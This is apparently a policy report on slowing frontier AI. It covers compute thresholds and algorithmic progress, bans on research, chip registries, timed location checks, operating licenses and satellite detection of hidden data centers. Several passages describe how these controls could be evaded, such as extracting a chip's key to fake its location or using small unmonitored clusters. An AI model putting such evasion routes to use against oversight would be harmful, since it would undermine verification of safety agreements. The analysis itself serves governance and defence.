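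Limiting each customer's use would not have stopped the largest campaign. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges work out at about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. Companies therefore look for patterns across many accounts and share what they find with other laboratories and cloud providers. The September advisory also suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objected that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know. Altered answers could also ruin safety studies, since researchers often send a model thousands of similar questions and could be mistaken for distillers. The agencies recommend informing legitimate researchers, but a company can do that only if it knows who they are.

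OpenAI and Anthropic both have terms of use that restrict training competing systems on their models' output. These terms can hinder a careful newcomer as much as a reckless one.

The US government's order behind Anthropic's June shutdown was a much blunter control, requiring a license before any foreign person could use the Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Two weeks later the government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that it later lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards.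 The order's legal basis was also uncertain, because the Commerce Department had long held that remote access to cloud software was not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued. A government that wants to restrict access by nationality needs to have both the legal authority and a working identity system in place before an emergency.

Releasing a model to a few trusted partners first is less disruptive and gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model can find. But the developer and its government then decide who may examine it. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. The institute did test an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as it described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An international agreement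 could make such access a right, so it would not depend on a company's goodwill.

Keeping all weights closed would harm the widest range of people. Researchers can examine and modify an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and small companies can build products on it cheaply. Nearly 200 American startups have urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. A restricted track could preserve many of these benefits by letting companies release models no more capable than those already available for download. Such releases would give outsiders little they do not already have.

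## Do better methods make limits on computing power obsolete?

A compute threshold stays the same until somebody changes it, but the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. Suppose a model needs C0 operations to train today, and better methods divide that number by g every year. After t years, a developer can train an equally capable model with

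required compute = C0 / g^t

If methods improve 3x a year (g = 3), the computing power required falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. At 1.5x a year, this takes 5.7 years. The 3x rate is a common estimate of past progress, while the 1.5x rate is an assumption about how fast progress might continue during a halt.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes two problems for a regulator as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Developers could eventually train a dangerous model in a declared data center without crossing the compute threshold, so the regulator has to keep lowering it. Small groups of unmonitored chips also become more useful. For example, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep unregistered would need two years to reach the treaty's training limit. After a tenfold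 improvement in methods, they could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### How fast is the requirement falling?

The 3x estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, and MIRI cited it when explaining its thresholds. Ho, who works at Epoch AI, now thinks progress is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he gives a best guess of 10x a year and an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x.

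MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of the main estimates. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach that level fell, then averages the results using subjective weights. At 60× a year, the compute required halves every two months.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Source of the figure | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
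|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Assumption for a halt | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2x | Low end of Ho's range | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10x | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60x | MIRI | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The last column shows how long a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would keep a dangerous system out of reach. It assumes that the system would take 10^26 FLOP to train today, but nobody knows the real figure.

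The rates are uncertain because companies often keep their training compute secret and because models soon score too high on any given test for it to show further progress. Across the studies Ho collected, the error bars run from 1.1x to 300x a year. He also concedes that his earlier work assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which could have made its estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high. Still, different approaches all suggest rapid progress. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far better than GPT-3 on a broad exam after a similar amount of training compute. Ho calculates a rate of 2x to 5x a year from such comparisons.

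On the forum LessWrong, a critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 60x was too high but 3x too low. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A developer catching up can use distillation and other shortcuts that depend on a stronger model. Those shortcuts aren't available to a developer trying to build a model more capable than any that exists, so the catch-up rate probably overstates how quickly a threshold stops protecting against entirely new abilities.

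### Cheaper use and cheaper training

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

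The 13-fold figure measures the cost of running a model, so it does not belong in the formula above. Competition and cheaper chips can lower that cost even if methods stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and adjusting for hardware prices. This left an efficiency gain of about 3x a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A company can also cut running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which uses more training compute.

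Methods that let a model run on less computing power make enforcement harder once a dangerous model exists. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An authority would therefore have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model, and there would be more of these clusters if the model needed less computing power.

### Compute spent after pre-training

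Developers now get much of their progress from post-training and from "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early in this shift that it would undermine rules aimed at one huge pre-training run. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thinks lawyers would have to interpret that wording quite broadly to cover reasoning. He also expected more companies to reach the frontier, which would make it harder for regulators to concentrate on a few large ones.

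Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator looking only at training compute would have been less concerned about GPT-5.

MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training closes part of this gap. No training threshold covers the compute used to run the model. Barnett accepts that authorities may also have to monitor inference, but thinks that reaching dangerous abilities this way might take enough compute to require large clusters, which the authorities would already be monitoring.

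### Can chip limits slow research too?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on computing capacity might also slow the improvements that make the limit less effective. The main evidence against this comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

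A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. By MIRI's team's reading of the same data, about two-thirds of them were developed with less computing capacity than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds with less than 10^22 FLOP. On that reading, the chip controls in MIRI's own treaty would have prevented only about a third. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in most current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight older chips. One H100 running at its full rated speed could do that much computation in about 11 hours. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the development of new methods in rival countries.

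His count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later testing of ideas on large models, so the research used more compute than he counted. It also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories, and some papers did not report enough detail for an estimate. But researchers with fewer chips might have designed smaller experiments, in which case a limit would have prevented even less.

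The amount of hardware used to develop new methods is also growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that trend continued until 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and a chip limit would have more effect than it would have had in the past.

Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. In the study's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

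If most gains depend on scale in this way, much of the apparent progress in methods came from applying a few old ideas with ever more compute, and that progress would slow if compute stopped growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases a forecast on a similar link between compute and better methods. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, it estimates that slower growth would add seven years to the time before AI can complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. However, the forecast assumes that AI cannot keep accelerating its own development through better software alone.

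The evidence for scale dependence is thin. Ho objects that the study extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude and does not account for better data or post-training. He believes better data explains much of the progress, including recent gains made without much growth in training compute.

Barnett's findings and the scale argument can both be right. The transformer took little computing power to discover, but its greatest benefits appeared only in large training runs. A small team under a chip limit could still have a good idea, but the limit could keep the team from learning whether the idea works at scale and from making full use of it. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, according to people in the industry, many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

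### How could anyone enforce a ban on research?

Since chip limits do not stop small experiments, MIRI's treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or that helps developers evade monitoring. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restriction of this kind. Neither he nor Scher defines exactly which research to forbid, and MIRI's team admits it does not yet have a workable definition. Without one, inspectors and scientists cannot know which research is forbidden.

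Scher catalogs 28 ways to check or support such a ban. Eight are aimed at secret projects, 12 at organizations that declare themselves to the authorities, and five at the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

Scher thinks the most promising ways to find secret projects are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. A government could offer whistleblowers anonymous channels, asylum for their families, and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors could also search buildings and computers at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections, but no member has ever used it.

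An AI system could review all code and experiment logs in declared organizations and report only possible violations to inspectors, so companies would not have to reveal other secrets. Inspectors would need proof that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Resident auditors would check compliance in person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. MIRI's team imagines that under a halt, OpenAI would continue to build products with existing models while a few American and Chinese auditors make sure that it does not return to frontier research.

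A list of approved training methods would link the research ban to the chip controls. Developers would have to submit their code for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors, probably using automated tools, would compare it with methods known before the agreement. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. A secret group could still invent methods on a few hidden chips, but it could not test them on declared chips in runs above the threshold. If the largest gains depend on scale, this would be a serious obstacle unless the group had its own large data center.

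The number of people to monitor depends on whom the authorities count. Leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and the MIRI team thinks a few hundred people are critical. About 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. One member of the team guesses that without the top 500 researchers, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. An efficiency gain of 3x a year would then become about 1.4x, close to the assumption used above, but a gain of 10x would become 2.2x, and required compute would still fall tenfold in three years.

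Scher expects a legal ban to cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls this estimate speculative too. Besides the risk that researchers emigrate, Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors into classified programs, even innocent ones.

### What changes when AI does the research

A ban that relies on watching a few thousand experts becomes much weaker if AI systems can replace them. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, instead of chips and skilled people. Nobody could detect it by noticing that experts had left their jobs or by interviewing their former colleagues.

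Developers have already begun to automate their work. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Scher wrote in June that humans were still important in AI research, but expected the balance to shift substantially within several years. Automation helps inspectors in one way, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

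If better AI produces better methods, which then produce better AI, the value of g in the formula would rise. Researchers disagree about whether this feedback would accelerate or die out, and the estimates Ho reviews are split between the two. A need for larger experiments could slow the feedback. According to a July 2026 report from Epoch AI, so could the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining their results.

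Scher suggests preventing companies from building such models. An agreement might limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But tests cannot currently establish the most a model can do, and a limit on new models would not affect existing ones. Barnett doubts that a government could prove it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

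The September 2026 essay *AI breakout time* proposes a threshold that accounts for this acceleration. The proposal is based on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the authorities would estimate how long a well-equipped team would need to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones, and keep that time at two to three years or more. If someone leaked a better training method, the authorities would lower the permitted level of capability and might order companies to destroy their strongest models.

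This addresses the main weakness of a fixed threshold, but it requires a good forecast of AI progress, which nobody has. It also could not reduce developers' capabilities below those of the best open-weight models, because those models can't be withdrawn once released. Each reduction would also take useful products away from law-abiding customers, so governments would face strong pressure to delay it.

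### Should AI research be public or secret?

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends making AI research public instead of suppressing it. The group previously wrote the widely read *AI 2027*. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under "total research transparency", developers have to open their AI research to one another and to the public. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea and describes it as the main way the authorities would decide what to regulate.

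Publishing research also helps secret projects. Plan A therefore tries to hold back new methods and get most of its progress from larger training runs. *Additional research for Plan A* argues that "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". A hidden project would have far fewer chips than the legal ones, so it would gain little from published methods that work well only at large scale.

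Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra chips "dry tinder", according to AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up on further work. If the agreement collapsed, developers could quickly redirect the chips to the research it had prevented. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that if past improvements depended on growing compute, that is moderate evidence that limits on algorithms will not work unless compute is limited too. An alternative, Plan A*, would restrict the supply of compute and let research continue at the slower pace this allows. One supporter thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, though he gives no calculation.

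A critic in the online discussion of Plan A fears that researchers will publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centers useless. He would therefore allow only people with security clearance to learn advanced methods, and would make it a crime to pass them on. As a warning about openness, he cites the transformer, which Google's researchers published and its competitors then used. American law already makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default, under the Atomic Energy Act, and lets the government block the publication of certain patent applications, under the Invention Secrecy Act.

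Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, agrees that restricting publication would have some benefits, but objects that it would harm free speech and make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether a company's safety claims are sound. He would consider stricter rules if they had political support and someone found a way to limit these harms.

Secrecy could also make an agreement less stable. The critic would place Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could secretly use it. The critic replied that secrecy would still gain time, but he expected disaster within a few years even if only the two governments had the method.

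How much the law limited free speech would depend on how much research it covered. Nuclear secrecy restricts a narrow subject that few people need for ordinary work, while general AI methods are useful in medicine, science and commerce. Computer scientists often develop their work in public code repositories, a practice that would have to change if authorities reviewed research before publication. Scher warns that governments could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. A narrower law might restrict detailed training methods but protect the publication of safety problems. That distinction would be hard to apply, because outside scientists often need to know how a company trained a model before they can judge whether it is safe.

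## Can every new AI chip be tracked?

Even a secret project with good researchers and methods needs AI chips, and very few factories can make them. An authority could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory instead of searching for them afterwards. Counting nearly all of them is realistic outside China, but it is harder to know where each chip is several years later and who is using it.

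### From design to data center

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, which made up more than half of the AI computing power sold in 2025. Google and Amazon design their own. These companies send most of their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, makes almost all advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

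An AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it, and SK Hynix sold more than half of it in 2025. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory on a common base. TSMC dominates this step too, with no competitor at a comparable scale. Server makers install the finished chips in servers, which they sell to data center owners, often through distributors.

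Inspectors at a small number of sites could thus see nearly every advanced AI chip before it is sold. Chips are harder to track after the sale. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), published in Fortune, argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up.

Researchers can work out who owns most frontier AI chips even without inspections. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Together, these 4.5 million chips could fill 4,500 clusters of 1,000, each large enough to break the strictest proposed training limit.

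China is building an AI chip supply chain that foreign inspectors cannot monitor. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes AI chips for Huawei without ASML's most advanced machines, and other Chinese companies are working on high-bandwidth memory. Their output is small compared with TSMC's, but outsiders have to estimate it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. The immediate problem is that foreign inspectors may not enter the known factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that an authority cannot track, but in China that would need the government's consent.

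The MATCH Act, now attached to the annual US defense bill, would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The act could keep this uncounted supply of chips small, but it would not make the chips easier to count.

The tools for following chips vary widely in how ready they are.

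| Tool | What it can establish | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production counts and factory inspections | How many chips exist | Companies count their own output, but international inspection is only a proposal |
| Registry of chips and owners | Who should have each chip | Proposal |
| Visits after a sale | Whether chips are where the owner says | In use on a small scale |
| Timed location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Prototypes, plus a free tool from Nvidia |
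| Cloud customer checks | Who is using a chip from a distance | In partial use, after a broader US rule stalled |
| Operating licenses | Whether a chip may keep running | Proposal |

### Counting chips and recording their owners

Chipmakers cut processors from silicon wafers, and some of the processors on each wafer are defective. Inspectors would compare the wafers entering a factory with the working processors, scrapped processors and finished chips that come out. They would also count the memory stacks that go into the chips. Suppose a type of chip needs eight memory stacks and a packaging plant receives eight million stacks, enough for a million chips. If the plant reports 950,000 finished chips and 30,000 scrapped ones, inspectors would have to find out what happened to the memory for the other 20,000.

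Even a 1% undercount of 20.2 million chips would miss about 200,000. Yet only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspections of chip factories.

A registry would then list each finished chip's serial number, owner and location. The owner would report every sale, move, failure and disposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of this kind, along with a chain of custody for chips and identity checks on buyers. Disposal reports need checking because an owner could report a working chip as broken. The authority could require owners to hand over broken chips or destroy them in front of an inspector.

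Inspectors could check whether the registry is accurate by visiting data centers, counting the chips, and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says countries could begin these visits immediately.

Inspectors would not have to read every serial number. If 100 of a site's 10,000 registered chips were missing, a random check of about 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 16 were missing, the number that MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep unregistered, inspectors would have to check about 1,700 for the same chance. A low threshold therefore makes inspections several times more expensive.

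Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run across many sites. A list of the largest data centers could therefore miss a large project.

### Checking a chip's location with timed signals

Between visits, an authority could ask the chips themselves where they are. Satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals often cannot get through a data center's walls and people can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

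1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows which chip is answering.
3. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.

Internet signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is about 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways,

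maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 km away. China is more than 1,800 km from the city, so the chip cannot be in China. A cautious authority could assume that the signal traveled at the full speed of light, which raises the limit to 1,200 km and still rules out China.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a paper on such protocols, notes that delay is not proportional to distance, because data often takes indirect routes and passes through different kinds of cable. A chip at its declared location can look far away if its connection is poor. A late or missing reply is a reason to investigate, but not evidence of smuggling.

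The method is more precise when a trusted server is nearby, and using several servers can narrow the area further. It can generally identify which country a chip is in, but it works less well near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a location in China.

Timed signals can't show where a chip is if somebody has extracted its secret key, because another device could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem. The problem is most serious when a government has the chips, since it can study them in a laboratory for as long as it likes. Timed signals should therefore be more reliable against a dishonest reseller than against a state breaking a treaty.

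One possible remedy is to recognize a chip by tiny physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Tee and Happel identified chips this way with up to 100% accuracy in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, but only in small-scale tests. Inspectors could also compare a random sample of chips with their remote replies, without needing new hardware.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

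Timed location checks have worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Nvidia announced its own tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a program that sends data about each chip's condition to Nvidia. Once a day, or on request, the program can also check a chip's identity and whether anyone has tampered with its configuration. Nvidia offers that check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100. The tool estimates location from server data and the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging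 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The tool was voluntary at first. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, was in that business. The requirement does not apply to other kinds of buyers, and the tool covers little more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites in person after delivery. Its chief executive told a Senate committee on December 3 that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

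The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The company already offers customers a free tool that estimates a chip's location. The technical objection is therefore weak for its newest chips, but stronger for older chips and for tracking that has to withstand a hostile government.

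The bill is not yet law, but on December 8, 2026, it appeared in the text of the annual defense bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The House could vote on the package that week. The measure has a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected to the plan in July, calling such curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

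The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose software, hardware or periodic on-site audits. Companies would have to report evidence of tampering and any failure of a mechanism to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The department would have two years from the law's passage to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them. If the law took effect this month on those terms, the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

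In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to these deadlines and points out that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. An inspection that the owner expects is much easier to prepare for. The committee's version would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip. Such a record would be the closest thing to a chip registry in American law. An agreement to slow AI would need a compulsory record that also covers chips in American data centers.

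### Should cloud companies identify their customers?

A chip can stay at its registered address while a customer in another country trains a model on it. The company renting out the chip is in the best position to notice. Some proposals would therefore require cloud companies to verify who their customers are and report very large computing jobs, much as banks check account holders and report suspicious payments. Koopmanschap and Barten find such checks in only two of the eight proposals they compare.

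The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and tell the department when one of them trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address and means of payment, the expected number of operations, and the planned dates of the run. An executive order by President Biden had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule, and this removed the basis for the reports on training.

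That threshold was ten times the level at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training, and 100 times MIRI's. A restricted track would need a much lower threshold. It would also need some way to combine reports from different companies, because each company sees only its own share of a customer's work.

The remote access rule of November 2026 brings back customer checks for overseas data centers to enforce export controls, not to monitor training. These checks also burden legitimate users. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". The executive still supported safeguards that keep out bad actors.

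### Chips that need a license to run

Tracking can help an authority discover that a chip is missing, while an operating license could stop the chip from working. In one design, the chip's built-in software allows it only a set running time or number of operations. Before this allowance runs out, the owner obtains a new license, which the authority has signed with its secret key. The chip checks the signature and renews the allowance. Without a valid license, it stops or slows down. The owner can deliver the license as a file, so the chip does not have to be online.

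A smuggled chip would then eventually become useless even if nobody found it, unless its new owner could defeat the lock. This would be much better than location checks, which only help investigators find smuggled chips. Reuters reported that Foster was already planning in 2025 to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips. No government requires such licenses yet.

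One objection is that licensing chips creates security risks. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could unlock every chip, and anyone who blocked new licenses could shut down data centers that hospitals or banks depend on. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early draft of the Chip Security Act avoided these risks by prohibiting features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Licenses that lasted for months would reduce the damage from short interruptions, but they would also let a smuggled chip run for months.

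Companies might also object that license requests reveal how much computing power they have and when they add more. Location checks raise fewer privacy concerns, because an authority may need to know only which country a chip is in.

Foreign buyers have the most reason to worry. China's cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether its chips contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security. That reassurance does not extend to licensing, because Washington could turn off a chip that needs its permission to run. Chinese companies would then have another reason to buy from domestic factories, whose output nobody outside China can count.

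Joint control would not fully solve this. If every license needed signatures from both the US and Chinese governments, either could disable the other's chips by refusing to sign, but if one signature were enough, neither could restrain the other. They could reduce the danger by requiring licenses only for chips beyond an agreed number, or by letting a neutral body sign when they disagree, but they would first have to trust that body and the hardware. Until they do, the more practical way to stop a chip is to keep it in a declared data center where inspectors can see that its power is off.

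## Could a hidden data center be found?

An authority can switch off only the chips it knows about. Some owners may never declare theirs, and a covert project could open new sites after an agreement begins. Outsiders could probably find a large hidden data center, especially during construction. A site with a dozen or so chips looks like any other small business from the outside, so finding it depends on records, informants, and whether the local government wants it found.

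### Which evidence needs the host state's consent?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts detection methods by the access they require. A government can use some methods without the other country's cooperation, while others work only if that country admits inspectors or equipment.

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | Is the host state's consent necessary? |
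|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible or infrared | Construction, cooling equipment, substations, heat | No |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | Yes, to enter its airspace |
| Ground sensors for vibration and noise | Machinery, including machinery underground | Usually, because they have to be near the site |
| Electricity records | Heavy use around the clock | Usually, because the utility holds the data |
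| Customs, bank and supplier records | Purchases of chips and other equipment | Not for records in other countries |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Whatever an insider knows | No, but the state can obstruct them |
| Short-notice inspections | The chips themselves | Yes |

Researchers disagree about whether a government can use electricity data to find a hidden data center in another country without cooperation. Wasil and colleagues count this among the methods a government can use alone, since spies might obtain the other country's grid data. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the utility has to cooperate. Their assumption is safer for planning, because a hostile state can falsify its data as well as withhold it.

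### What satellites can find

Researchers already locate large data centers from public information. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, staff search news reports and building permits for an address, then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images. Even low-resolution images show when workers clear the land. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia.

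Locating chips is much harder than learning who owns them. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but the buildings it had identified held only about 3 million, or 15% of the world's total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so an authority that could demand records from the owners would do much better. It also expects to miss some data centers that no news report or database mentions, and warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

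Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable by satellite if nobody is deliberately hiding them. Below that size, detection becomes much harder, mainly because of cooling. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small need cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings.

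| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else such equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The 10 MW figure is based on a single test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish where detection fails, and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites.

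A national search would also have to avoid false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, inspectors would have 59,000 false alarms to check.

Infrared images could help distinguish data centers from other buildings. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a large Bitcoin-mining site in Texas that was detailed enough to show activity in the cooling systems and substations. SatVu already knew the site's location, so the image is better evidence that satellites can check a suspected site than that they can find an unknown one. It is also hard to tell an AI data center from other kinds by satellite.

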